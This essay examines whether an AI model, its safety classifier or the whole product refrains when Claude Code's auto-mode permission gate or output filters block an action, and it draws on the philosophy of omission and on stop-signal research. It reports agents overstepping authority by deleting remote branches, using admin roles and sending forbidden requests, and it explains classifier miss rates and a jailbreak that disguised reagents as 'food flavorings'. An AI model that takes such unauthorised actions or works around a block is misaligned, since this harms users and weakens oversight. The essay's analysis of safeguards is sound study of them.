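# Who refrains when a filter or another system layer blocks an AI's action

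## How an AI system's layers block an action

An AI product usually combines a trained model with other components. The model is the network that produces text and, in products that act on a computer, tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, edit a file or fetch a web page. Some of the other components can stop a request before it reaches the model, an answer before it reaches the user, or a tool call before it runs. These are called blocking layers. The whole system is the model and its blocking layers, as deployed.

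When a layer blocks an AI's action, it may prevent harm, and people tend to report that "the AI" refused or held back. Refraining roughly means intentionally not doing something that one is aware of and could do. If a filter intercepts a model's command, it is unclear which part of the product, if any, refrained. The answer affects where people attribute intent and whom they credit or blame.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of incidents in which its coding agent, Claude Code, went further than users wanted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post of 25 March 2026, adapts one of them as an example of what the company's newer permission gate should block. A permission gate is a blocking layer that decides whether a tool call the model has issued may run. In the example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch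 is a separate line of work in a code repository; programmers keep local branches on their own machines and share remote ones through a server. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

Small changes to the story produce five cases:

- The held-back case: the model could delete the branches but asks the user first.
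- The stopped case: the model issues the delete command and a permission gate blocks it.
- The stopped-then-stops case: the gate blocks the command, and the model reads the notice and gives up the deletion.
- The backed-up case: the model holds back, but the gate would have blocked any attempt.
- The never-reached case: an input filter rejects the request before the model reads it.

The remote branches survive in all five. Someone who looked only at the repository the next morning could not tell which case had occurred.

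### What the model has done when the block falls

An input filter checks each request first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Anthropic built to block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier, here a smaller language model trained to sort harmful text from harmless, assesses the prompt alone, before any answer exists. If the filter rejects the prompt and the system never runs the main model, the main model does not process the prompt, attempts nothing and receives no notice of the rejection.

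An empty answer does not prove that this happened, though. The stage of the same system that uses the least compute is a linear probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activations. Those activations exist only once the model has begun to process the text. A block triggered by the probe can therefore come after the model has read the request but before it has produced a word of output. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade for Google's model similar to Anthropic's, in which a probe runs first and two thresholds determine how much traffic continues to a language model that uses more compute.

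Anthropic's programming interface also provides a clearer case of a model never receiving a request. Under an optional setting called fallback, the system hands a blocked request to a different model, which answers instead. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in that conversation can go straight to the second model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that a turn sent straight to the second model carries no marker of a handover, "because no model declined that turn".

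If the request gets through, the model may refuse it in ordinary text. In that case no other component has stopped anything, so Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a model's own refusals separately from classifier stops and from input checks that return an error.

Otherwise the model starts to answer, and an output classifier checks the answer as it is produced. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the classifier checks the answer in batches of tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time). It checks each batch alongside the prompt because attackers had gotten models to disguise their answers, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless in isolation. When the classifier cuts the answer off, the model has already begun doing what it was not supposed to do and may be most of the way through. Generation ends there,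 so the model has no chance to reconsider.

The model usually has no record of the block afterwards either, because Anthropic instructs developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or to clear the conversation, before they continue. Fallback complicates this, because if the classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the second model continues from the first model's partial text. The two models then each write part of a single reply, with the block between the parts.

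Tool calls go to the permission gate. By then the model has done its part by writing the complete command, and only the gate can keep it from reaching the server. The gate is also the layer that ordinarily reports a block to the model, through a denial that the model reads before its next step. Some permission rules work earlier. In Claude Code, a rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the model, so the model cannot attempt the call. A narrower rule, such as one against deletion commands, leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls when the model makes them. Anthropic describes permission rules as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model"; instructions in a prompt affect only what the model tries to do.

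Finally, some monitors only report. They flag a session for people to examine later, after the command has run, and the model receives no notice. Such a monitor doesn't block anything, but it may differ from one that does only in how it is connected to the system. Cunningham and colleagues measured how often their classifier would flag real traffic by running it in shadow deployment, where its flags had no effect on users. If the same classifier were connected to the output stream, it would block the text it flagged.

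### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic worried that users had stopped reading them. Users could also switch the prompts off. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a research preview of auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to approve actions in the user's place.

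In the March design, an action could pass through three tiers. In the first, a fixed list of read-only tools, such as file reads and text searches, ran immediately, as did narrow commands the user had approved in advance. In the second, edits to files inside the project ran without review because the user could inspect and reverse them through version control. Everything else went to the classifier in the third tier, including shell commands, web requests and attempts to launch more agents. The branch deletion belongs in this third tier because it is a shell command that reaches a shared server.

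The classifier, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, worked in two stages. It first produced a single token, yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer was to block, it took the same input again and reasoned step by step before giving a final verdict. Its criteria included more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or weakening security. They also included strict instructions for deciding what the user had authorised. For example, a request to clean up branches did not authorise a batch deletion, and anything the agent decided on its own counted as unauthorised until the user said otherwise.

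The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it judges what the agent did without access to the agent's reasons. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose, including its reasoning, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also strips out tool results, because they may contain hostile instructions. A separate probe scans those results and adds a warning for the main model, but it doesn't stop anything.

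Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might issue a dangerous command. It may be overeager and exceed its authority while trying to help. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared branch for its own. It may have been hijacked by planted text, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it was not seeing this last case in practice. The gate responds the same way in all four cases, so a denial is decent evidence that the model issued a forbidden command but very weak evidence of why.

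The model receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. The session then continues. After three consecutive denials, or twenty in total, the March version stopped the model and brought in the user, or ended the process if no user was present. So the case where the model is only blocked and the case where it is blocked and then chooses to stop are identical until the denial arrives, and differ only in how the model responds to it.

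Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | Benign calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data-theft attempts missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
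| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure covers the cases most like the branch deletion, but it comes from only about nine misses in 52, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 9% and 30%. It also measures only how often the gate misses such a command once the model has issued it, not how often models issue one. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as approval for more than it covered.

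### What has changed since auto mode became the default

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced a week earlier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The mechanism is broadly the same, but several details relevant to the five cases have changed.

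The classifier now runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers carry out the review as part of the model's own requests. In most sessions, the model now receives only the name of the rule as the reason for a block, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". The thresholds of three and twenty remain, but reaching one with no user present no longer ends the process. The action does not run, and the model keeps working. The default rules now allow pushing changes to a repository's main branch, which the March rules blocked.

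The rule most relevant to the old branches remains in some form. The classifier blocks the agent from deleting stored resources that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. A specific request can lift this kind of block. In its settings guide, Anthropic says that "clean up the repo" does not authorise a forced push (one that overwrites the shared history), but "force-push this branch" does. A smaller class of hard denials, with data exfiltration as the built-in example, applies whatever the user says.

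Some blocks now involve no judgement of the action. If the server's check times out or returns something unreadable, Claude Code denies the call rather than run it unreviewed. Anthropic (2026) extended this in a release of 6 November. In sessions with telemetry or feature flags switched off, Claude Code now asks the user about a call the server cannot check, or denies it, instead of falling back on a built-in classifier. A harmless command can therefore be blocked, as the branch deletion was, even though no component has judged it dangerous.

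Auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though the model still asks when the user's prompt depends on it. In the held-back case, the model holds back by asking first. Auto mode therefore adds the gate and also makes the model somewhat less likely to hold back by asking, so some held-back cases would probably become stopped ones for that reason alone.

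In the August announcement, Anthropic reported a coding study in which 1,053 paid testers saw one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected these commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The research firm Apollo Research also attacked the classifier with synthetic dangerous actions, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Neither result replaces the March figures, because the commands came from different sets and Apollo's were deliberately more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude unprompted.

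Denials are fairly common in ordinary work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of one team's session transcripts at the software company Gusto since mid-May contained one. Anthropic also describes three blocked actions from its own offices. In the first, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the second, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, the agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. By Anthropic's account, the agent stopped pursuing the blocked action after each denial and either found a safer path or checked with the user.

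### Attempt, act and outcome

A model attempts an action when it issues the output or tool call that would have been the action if nothing had stopped it. The act is completed when the command runs. The outcome is what follows in the world, such as missing branches or the loss of a colleague's work. A gate can stop an attempt from becoming a completed act, but a completed act can also occur without the expected outcome. If a colleague has a copy of every deleted branch, for example, the deletion has happened but nobody has lost anything.

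*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows how much an agent's record can depend on whether one counts attempted or completed violations. Dhuri tested three coding agents, with their makers' permission prompts switched off, on small repositories that contained temptations such as a forbidden route on a mock web service and a destructive shortcut. For 90 steps, a simple filter stood in front of the service to block and log forbidden requests. Agents sent eleven such requests across five of those steps, and the filter stopped them all. All five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, which would show no violations behind the filter if only completed ones were counted.

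In another 45 runs without a filter, forbidden requests reached the service in seven. The service refused them in three of the seven, so even without a filter, an attempted action did not always succeed. The service was a mock, so none of these requests could have done real damage. These results do not show whether the filter changed the agents' behaviour, because the counts are small and a scripting error gave agents in the filtered and unfiltered runs different instruction files.

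An attempt is harder to separate from the act when the action is an answer. A system can block a deletion command after the AI issues it and before it runs, but with a paragraph of dangerous instructions there may be no such gap. If the reply is streamed, the user receives it piece by piece, so a classifier that cuts it off halfway prevents only the rest of an act already under way.

### Who refrained?

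Four answers are available to someone who asks who refrained from deleting the remote branches.

One answer is that the model refrained from deleting the branches. On this view, their survival counts as evidence of the model's good dispositions, and any intention not to delete them belongs to the model.

When a filter or another system layer blocks an AI's action, the layer is what refrains. Credit for a good block, and blame for a bad one, would then point towards that layer and the people who built and tuned it.

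Claude Code as a whole product declined to delete the branches, much as a company can decline a contract that one of its departments has already drafted. Intent, if there was any, would belong to the product, and so would responsibility in the first instance.

When a model attempts an action and a filter or another system layer blocks it, nobody refrains. The layer prevents the action, where preventing means stopping an act or event that something else started or would have started. Nobody would deserve credit for refraining, though someone might still be responsible for the attempt.

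The right answer may differ across the five cases, and everyday descriptions often confuse them. One Gusto engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed recalled a block this way: "It was drifting from what I'd originally asked, and it checked in." The engineer used "it" for both the model, which drifted, and a classifier outside the model's control, which made the check. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, la modalità auto ora è predefinita su Pro e Max* also confuses the cases. It recounts a test in which someone filled a folder with fake backups and asked the agent to clear out old ones left from a migration months before. The agent noticed that the files were only hours old and offered a menu of options, with waiting and checking already selected. The article credits auto mode, but it describes no blocked command, so on the facts given this is a held-back case, in which the model itself refrained.

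The difference matters in practice because a harmless result can come from a well-disposed model or from a good filter, and the two fail in different circumstances. Suppose a hundred users make the vague request about old branches. If the model always asks first, no remote branches disappear. If it always issues the deletion and the gate misses 17% of such commands, about seventeen users lose branches, and any user who has switched the gate off loses them too. However, a filter can still stop the command when planted text has hijacked an otherwise well-disposed model.

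Claude Code lets a project keep standing instructions in a file, which both the model and the classifier that can block its actions read. A line such as "never force push" therefore affects both, so the two sources of restraint are not separate in a real deployment. If no forced push ever occurs in that project, the model may have followed the instruction or may never have had a reason to force push, and the classifier was instructed to block one in either case.

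## What refraining is, and whether the model or the blocking layer did it

Philosophers of action distinguish refraining from merely not acting, because people can earn credit or blame for what they refrain from doing, but usually earn neither for other things they happen not to do. These philosophers write mostly about humans, so to apply their definitions to a model, we have to assume for now that it can be aware of its options and intend things.

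### Refraining, omitting and merely not doing

Most of what an agent does not do is mere non-performance rather than omission. In *Taking Some of the Mystery out of Omissions*, Zimmerman (1981) points out that he is not omitting to sunbathe in the Bahamas, although he is not doing it, because he could not be on the beach right now. In his broadest sense, a person omits to do something when she has the ability and the opportunity to do it but does not.

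Ordinary usage is narrower. The philosopher Randolph Clarke argued in a 2014 book that a failure to act counts as an omission only where some norm, standard or ideal called for the act, as Nelkin and Rickless explain in their review, *Omissions*. Clarke's recurring example is a man who promises his wife he will buy milk on the way home, but gets lost in thought and drives past the shop. He could have stopped and believed he could, but he did not notice that he was failing to, so his omission was unintended.

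Refraining is intentional omission. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete five branches. An agent that deletes four and loses track of the fifth has unintentionally omitted to delete it. An agent that leaves the fifth alone because it holds unmerged work has refrained. An agent working in another company's repository, with no access to the branch, has neither omitted to delete it nor refrained from deleting it. It merely doesn't delete it.

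A person can knowingly omit an action without refraining from it. Zimmerman rejects definitions on which people refrain from whatever they know they can do and know they are not doing, because those definitions include people who are still undecided. A bystander who cannot decide whether to help a crash victim knows that he could help and that he isn't helping, but he has not decided against helping.

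### Three accounts of refraining

The least demanding definition comes from the chapter "Act and Ability" in von Wright's *Norm and Action* (1963). An agent forbears to do something on a given occasion if and only if he can do it and does not. Von Wright called this the weakest of several senses. In a stronger sense, the agent also knows that he can do it, and in a still stronger one he also decides not to. In the strongest, he is also tempted to do it, which is what people usually mean by "abstaining".

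Von Wright counted an agent who tries to do something within his ability and fails as forbearing from it. This definition suits a logic of norms, because an agent with the ability and the opportunity to do something then always either does it or forbears from it. It also oddly implies that the model in the stopped case forbore from deleting the branches. But von Wright presented the definition as a choice of terminology that others were free to make differently, and he thought "failing to do" might fit ordinary speech better than "forbearing".

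In his 1971 paper *The Language of Not Doing*, the American philosopher Myles Brand held that a person refrains from an action if and only if he does not perform it and performs some other action to prevent himself from performing it. In Brand's example, which Clarke retells in *Freedom, Responsibility, and Omitting to Act*, a policeman holds his arm tensely at his side to keep himself from shooting a fleeing suspect.

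The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* puts both ideas into symbols. Let BAp mean that the agent brings it about that p, ABp that the agent is able to bring it about that p, and RFp that the agent refrains from bringing it about that p. A definition close to Brand's is then

RFp = BA¬BAp

and von Wright's is

RFp = ¬BAp ∧ ABp.

In the first formula, the agent brings it about that she does not bring about p. This requires more than simply not bringing about p. For example, nobody brings about the truths of logic, but that isn't because of anything anyone does. In some formal systems, the two definitions are provably equivalent.

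Walton (1980) argues in *Omissions and Other Negative Actions* that Brand's definition is too broad. A patrolman shouts "Stop or I'll fire" at a fleeing youth, then fires and misses. He has not shot the youth, and he shouted to avoid shooting him, so by Brand's definition he refrained. In Walton's other example, Cass has her jaws wired shut to keep herself from eating. Two weeks later she sees a chocolate cake and tries to gorge on it through the wires. She fails, but it would be strange to say that she refrained. The definition may also be too narrow, because someone can refrain from eating a pastry without doing anything in particular to stop himself.

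Clarke builds his account around cases like the pastry. He accepts that some refraining works as Brand described, and that some is simply an action described negatively, such as a mime holding still. But someone who sees a "fresh paint" sign and doesn't touch the paint may not decide anything or restrain himself. His arms may just keep hanging at his sides. Clarke holds that an intention makes this refraining.

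Clarke's *Negative Agency* gives conditions that together are enough for refraining. The agent has the ability and opportunity to do the thing and believes that she can. She intends not to do it, both shortly before and at the time. That intention prevents her from doing it while leaving her in control, so she could still change her mind. She is also aware that she is not doing it. Clarke does not claim that every case of refraining meets all of these conditions. A walker at a fork may take the shorter path, knowing that he will miss the view from the other one. He then intentionally does not take the scenic path, even if his only intention was to take the short one. Similarly, a model that intends to ask the user first, and realises that this means not deleting yet, does not need a separate intention not to delete.

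Someone looking for the refraining itself may therefore find nothing. Clarke argues in *Absence of action* (2012) that in many cases of omission, nothing in the world is the omission. Someone who searches an agent's log for its act of holding back may find a question to the user, or nothing at all.

### The five cases on a checklist

These accounts give four conditions for refraining: the agent was able to do the thing, was aware that it could, intended not to, and made no attempt. Ability and awareness appear in both Clarke's account and von Wright's stronger senses. The intention condition comes from Clarke, and the no-attempt condition comes from Walton's counterexamples. The last two conditions overlap, since an agent that is trying to delete the branches does not, at that moment, intend to leave them alone. The no-attempt condition has its own column because a record of tool calls shows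 attempts but not intentions.

| Case | Able to delete? | Aware that it could? | Intended not to? | Made no attempt? | Did the model refrain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the user answers | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | Knew how, but the gate stopped it | Believed it could | No | No | No |
| Stopped-then-stops | As above at first; perhaps by another route later | Depends on what it believed after the denial | Only after the denial | Only after the denial | Not from the first deletion; perhaps from a second |
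| Backed-up | Knew how, but the gate would have stopped it | Believed it could | Yes | Yes | Yes, if knowing how is enough |
| Never-reached | No opportunity | No | No | Yes | No |

When a request never reaches the model, the model meets the condition about attempts but none of the other conditions for refraining. Anyone who counted only attempts would therefore group a model that never received the request with one that decided against acting on it.

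In the held-back case, the model refrains from deleting the branches only until the user answers, and if the user says yes it will delete them. Clarke calls such refraining episodic and contrasts it with his own twenty years without a cigarette, for which he thinks any credit covers the whole period, including the nights he slept through. Evidence that a model refrains in anything like this sustained way would have to come from its behaviour over many sessions.

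"Knew how" refers to general ability, which von Wright distinguished from the ability to do something on a particular occasion. An agent may have learned how to do a kind of thing and usually succeed, but be unable to do it on one occasion because something is in the way. Prevention involves both senses, since an agent can be prevented only from doing what he is generally able to do. The gate stops the model from succeeding on one occasion but leaves its general ability intact.

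Whether the model refrained in the backed-up case depends on which sense refraining requires. Zimmerman imagines a man who watches a car accident from his rocking chair and decides not to help, unaware that someone has fastened him to the chair. In Zimmerman's view, the man omits to try to help but does not omit to help, because he could not have helped. By the same reasoning, the backed-up model refrained only from trying to delete the branches.

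### The component argument

For the stopped case, the definitions support an argument that no single component refrained:

1. The model issued the delete command in order to delete the remote branches.
2. An agent that tries to do something and fails because something else stops it has not refrained from doing it.
3. So the model did not refrain from deleting the branches.
4. The gate stopped the model's command. It had no deletion of its own to hold back.
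5. An agent can refrain only from acts of its own. Stopping another's act is prevention.
6. So the gate did not refrain from deleting the branches.
7. No other component is a better candidate, so no single component refrained.

Step 1 is only the claim that the model intended to delete the branches. The model may have thought that "clean up old branches" covered the remote ones. In that case it tried to delete branches but did not try to exceed its authority, although the same command would have done both. Someone can therefore conclude from the blocked command that the model did not refrain, without having any evidence that it meant to go against the user.

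Step 2 rests on cases like Cass and the patrolman. Walton adds a physician who attempts a kidney transplant and fails. It would be false to say that she omitted to do the transplant. In von Wright's weakest sense of forbearing, an agent who tries and fails still forbears, so anyone who adopts that sense has to reject this step. But a model whose every destructive command was blocked by a gate would then forbear every time, just like a model that never issued one, so forbearing in this sense cannot support credit. In von Wright's stronger sense, in which the agent decides to leave the thing undone, the blocked model did not forbear.

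The formula for refraining close to Brand's shows why step 5 is plausible. It includes the same agent twice, once bringing something about and once not. If the agent who does not bring something about is someone else, the formula describes prevention. A bank guard who stops a robbery has not thereby refrained from robbing the bank, whatever his intentions. Von Wright says that hindering an agent from doing something is forcing him to forbear it, but even in this usage it is the stopped agent who forbears.

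The gate's own acts are blocking commands and letting them through. If it can refrain from anything, it refrains from blocking when it approves a command it could have stopped. So any refraining by the gate happens when the model's command runs.

### Objections to the argument

A tool call is a request that another part of the product carries out, so one could argue that the deletion would have been that part's act, just as shredding is the act of the clerk at the shredder, whoever ordered it. A clerk who reads the order and leaves the files alone refrains from shredding them. This is a serious challenge to step 4, but it does not identify a component that refrained, because the product divides the clerk's work between two components. The classifier assesses the command but cannot run it, while the software that runs commands could delete the branches but executes whatever the gate lets through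 without assessing it. Neither has both the ability and the awareness. Together they might, which is one reason to consider composite agents.

A model that is blocked and then stops trying raises a different difficulty, because the argument covers only the first command. Walton considers splitting the patrolman's conduct into two acts, so that he refrains while he shouts and ceases to refrain when he fires. The order can also be reversed, as when a patrolman fires, misses and lowers his gun. He has refrained from a second shot but not from the first. Similarly, a model that reads the denial and gives up on the deletion may refrain from a second attempt.

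Whether the model refrains from deleting the branches after a denial depends on what it thinks it can still do. If it believes that the denial closes off every way of deleting them, it doesn't refrain on Clarke's or Zimmerman's account, because both require some belief that the action is possible. If it sees that it could delete them one by one through a different tool, and leaves them alone, it refrains from doing that. Claude Code's denials include an instruction not to work around the block, which would be pointless if no such routes ever existed. The model may deserve some credit for respecting the block, but the gate stopped the first command from deleting the branches.

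Another objection is that a model may issue commands freely because it expects something to check them. An employee who drafts a contract and sends it up for signature has not tried to bind the company. Von Wright thought it contradictory to say "I try although I know that I shall fail", which implies that a model certain of being blocked would not be trying to delete anything. If issuing the call is a way of asking the gate for permission, step 1 is false, and the stopped case resembles the held-back one, where the model asks the user.

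Asking the user leaves the branches in place until the user approves, whereas a tool call deletes them unless the gate blocks it, which it sometimes fails to do. Auto mode is also badly suited to asking through tool calls, because the classifier never receives the agent's prose, so the model cannot attach a doubt to its command. The objection could still be right about a particular model. One test is whether the model issues the same command when it knows that nothing will check it, in which case it was probably not asking.

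Some blocks, such as those that follow a timed-out check, involve no judgement of the command. This does not affect the argument, because something can prevent an action without judging it, just as a jammed door keeps people out.

A mistaken block is harder to classify when it stops a model that was about to hold back. Suppose the model has just concluded that it should ask before deleting any branches, and an output classifier misclassifies a phrase and cuts the turn off. The model intended not to delete the branches and did not delete them. In *Reply to Sartorio*, Clarke describes a similar human case. Diana decides not to jump into a pond to save a drowning child. At that moment, scientists happen to test a chip they had implanted in her brain. The chip causes everything she thinks and does next, and she walks over for a better view. Clarke denies that Diana intentionally omitted to jump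 in, because her own intention had no influence on anything that followed. By that standard, the interrupted model did not refrain either.

Shepherd, in *Causalism and Intentional Omission*, finds this standard unexplained. An intention can cause all sorts of later thoughts, and he sees no reason why causing one of them should make an omission intentional. He requires instead that the intention cause a disposition not to do the thing. The interrupted model could have had that disposition just before the cut, so it could pass Shepherd's test while failing Clarke's. The disagreement is narrow, but a false alarm from an output classifier could produce this situation.

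### Whether a model can intend anything

A more radical view is that nothing refrained in any of the five cases, because neither the model nor the blocking layer has intentions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends the claim about the model. He grants that language models produce coherent text that people can assess by norms. But he holds that probabilistic mappings from input to output, learned from data, fully characterise how the models operate, and that their apparent intentionality is derived. A printed sentence has derived intentionality, since it is about something only because people use it that way. Keshet also holds that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments and attribute its actions to itself.

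The radical view and the component argument agree about the stopped case but disagree about the held-back case. Under the component argument, the model can count as having refrained in the held-back case, while the radical view implies that the question to the user was more output and nobody held anything back. A sceptic could still say that the model forbore in von Wright's weakest sense, which requires neither awareness nor intention, but the stopped model forbore in that sense too.

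Interpretationists reply that it is right to ascribe an intention to a system when doing so explains and predicts its behaviour, and that the intention need not be a hidden item inside the system. This view is most associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a model asks before deleting remote branches, asks again when the user rewords the request, asks before dropping a shared database table, and goes ahead once the user confirms. We can predict all of this by ascribing to the model an intention to check before destroying anything shared. If the model asks only when the request contains the word "delete", the ascription predicts its behaviour badly and should be withdrawn.

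Other philosophers look inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for beliefs, desires and intentions by examining both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions drawn from several theories of representation. Representation alone would not be enough for refraining, because a model could represent that the branches are shared and the deletion irreversible, and still issue the command. In work discussed on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams addresses this gap by asking whether any of a model's internal representations resemble intentions as distinct from beliefs. He considers features such as planning and directive function, roughly whether a state steers what the system does.

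Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that examining a model's internals is enough to establish what it intended. They consider the methods for matching internal features or circuits to everyday categories such as belief and intention too fragile to do this, and they want to ground interpretation in behaviour. If they are right, evidence about what a blocked model intended has to come from how it acts across many situations, and a single blocked command is a small part of that evidence.

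More data may not end the dispute. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the wider quarrel over these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. For the branch deletion, however, someone can consistently accept both the interpretationist reply and Keshet's conclusion, and hold that the model refrained but deserves no moral credit for it. The interpretationist reply supports saying that the held-back model intended to ask first, because that usefully predicts what it will do next time. Keshet's conclusion concerns moral responsibility, which a useful prediction does not establish.

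An interpretationist also has to apply the same standard to the gate. If the gate is a fixed rule that blocks every command matching a pattern, ascribing intentions to it explains nothing that the rule doesn't already explain. But the classifier in auto mode is itself a Claude model. If behaviour justifies ascribing intentions to the agent, it may also justify ascribing to the classifier an intention to keep the branches safe. The classifier would then be more like the bank guard, who also intends to protect something, and step 5 would apply to it in the same way.

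## Whether the whole system can be what refrained

The component argument rules out any single part of the product as what refrained, but it leaves open whether the parts together refrained. The parts of a person don't refrain either. When a woman on a diet turns down a slice of pie that she badly wants, one process in her brain has overridden another, yet people say that she refrained, not that the overriding process did or that nobody did.

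The same description could fit the stopped case. An agent has not refrained if something else stops it, but if the agent is the whole system, the gate is part of the agent. The delete command passed between components without leaving the system, so it may count as the system's impulse rather than its attempt. The system could delete the branches, because it includes the software that runs commands, and one of its components assessed the deletion and rejected it. The whole system therefore meets more of the conditions for refraining than any single component does. A streamed answer fits less well, because cutting it off is more like breaking off in the middle of an insult than keeping quiet.

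How far the comparison holds depends on how a person's parts work together.

### How people stop an action

Psychologists often study stopping with the stop-signal task. A participant presses a left or right key as fast as possible to match an arrow on a screen. On about a quarter of trials, a stop signal appears shortly after the arrow, and the participant tries not to press. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) explains that the computer usually delays the signal a little more after each successful stop and a little less after each failure. As a result, participants stop on about half of the trials with a signal.

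A successful stop leaves nothing to time, so researchers infer its speed from a model by the psychologists Gordon Logan and William Cowan. In this model, the arrow starts a "go runner" and the stop signal starts a "stop runner". Whichever finishes first determines whether the participant presses the key. If the two run independently, the participant presses whenever

go time < delay before the stop signal + stopping time.

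Suppose a participant presses on 54% of stop trials, and the signal comes 250 milliseconds after the arrow on average. If 54% of the participant's ordinary presses take less than 530 milliseconds, the stopping time is about 530 − 250 = 280 milliseconds. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the average of 281 milliseconds that Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014) estimated for 24 young adults in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*.

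The race looks much like a model and a blocking layer. One process leads towards an action and another can cut it off, but the second sometimes finishes too late or, as Verbruggen and colleagues note, never starts. However, people also adjust between races. Participants who expect a stop signal tend to slow down and wait for it. Verbruggen and colleagues treat this as a nuisance and recommend keeping stop signals rare and telling participants not to wait. But this slowing also shows that people start an action differently when they expect to have to stop.

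The experimenter gives the stop signal, but people often hold back without any such signal. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Brass and Haggard (2007) had 15 people choose when to press a key and sometimes cancel the press at the last moment. An area of the fronto-median cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, was more active when participants prepared a press and cancelled it than when they completed it. Brass and Haggard proposed that this area is part of a control structure for withholding intended actions. If so, the brain might contain something like a built-in gate.

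Later evidence was less clear. Schel and colleagues, including Brass and Haggard, gave their 24 participants a second task. A marble rolled down a ramp, and participants had to press a button to stop it if it turned green. If it stayed white, they could choose whether to stop it, and they let it roll 53% of the time. The area from the 2007 study did not stand out in the overall comparison between choosing not to press and choosing to press. It stood out only when few green marbles had come just before, and only at a more lenient statistical threshold.

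The network active when participants chose not to press overlapped considerably with the one active when they obeyed a stop signal. But choosing to press activated much of the same network, so some of the overlap may reflect making a choice rather than stopping. How often participants chose not to press also did not predict how quickly they stopped on a signal.

The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet suggested that people can consciously veto an action that their brains have unconsciously begun to prepare. In *There Is No Free Won't* (2013), Filevich, Kühn and Haggard studied brain activity before a decision to hold back. They recorded 13 people who, on some trials, chose freely between pressing a key at once and pressing it after the shortest possible delay. Preparatory activity just before the cue to choose was weaker when participants went on to delay. The researchers found no such difference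 when an instruction told participants which to do. The sample was small, and delaying a press is not the same as not pressing at all. Still, the result suggests that a decision to hold back depends partly on how strongly the brain was already preparing to act.

None of these studies establishes that the brain has a separate supervisor that we could credit with the restraint. This supports the whole-system answer in one respect, because it means a person can refrain even if no part of her does. It also weakens the comparison with Claude Code, where the gate is a separate supervisor.

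### Willpower in a divided mind

A closer philosophical parallel is Sripada (2012). *How is Willpower Possible?* starts from a puzzle about the common assumption among philosophers that people who act intentionally do what they most want to do. On this view, a dieter who most wants the pie will eat it without trying to resist, and one who most wants to keep to her diet doesn't need willpower, so it is hard to see how anyone could use willpower against her strongest desire.

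Sripada's solution is to divide the mind into an emotional system and a deliberative one, each of which produces desires to act. Only the deliberative system can exercise willpower, and only the motives within that system determine whether it does. In his example, Mike, who is terrified of dogs, is visiting his boss when her Labrador starts pawing at his legs. His strongest desire is to run, but he judges that running would make a scene, and he keeps himself on the sofa.

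The desire to stay can win even though it is weaker, because it does not have to overpower the fear by itself. Sripada compares it to a forklift driver's desire to raise a heavy load. The desire only gets the driver to press a button, and the machine supplies the strength to lift the load. Similarly, the desire to stay activates regulatory processes in Mike's mind, which have their own power to suppress the urge to run.

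This resembles the stopped case, in which one system produces the drive and another blocks it for separate reasons. Sripada also considers the objection that an action cannot belong to the whole person if only part of the mind starts and sustains it. He replies that almost every action draws on only some of a person's motives. When a callous man forgets his wife's birthday, a memory subsystem has failed to supply the date, yet we blame the man because the forgetting reflects what he cares about. By this standard, an action belongs to a person if it reflects at least some of his cares or commitments.

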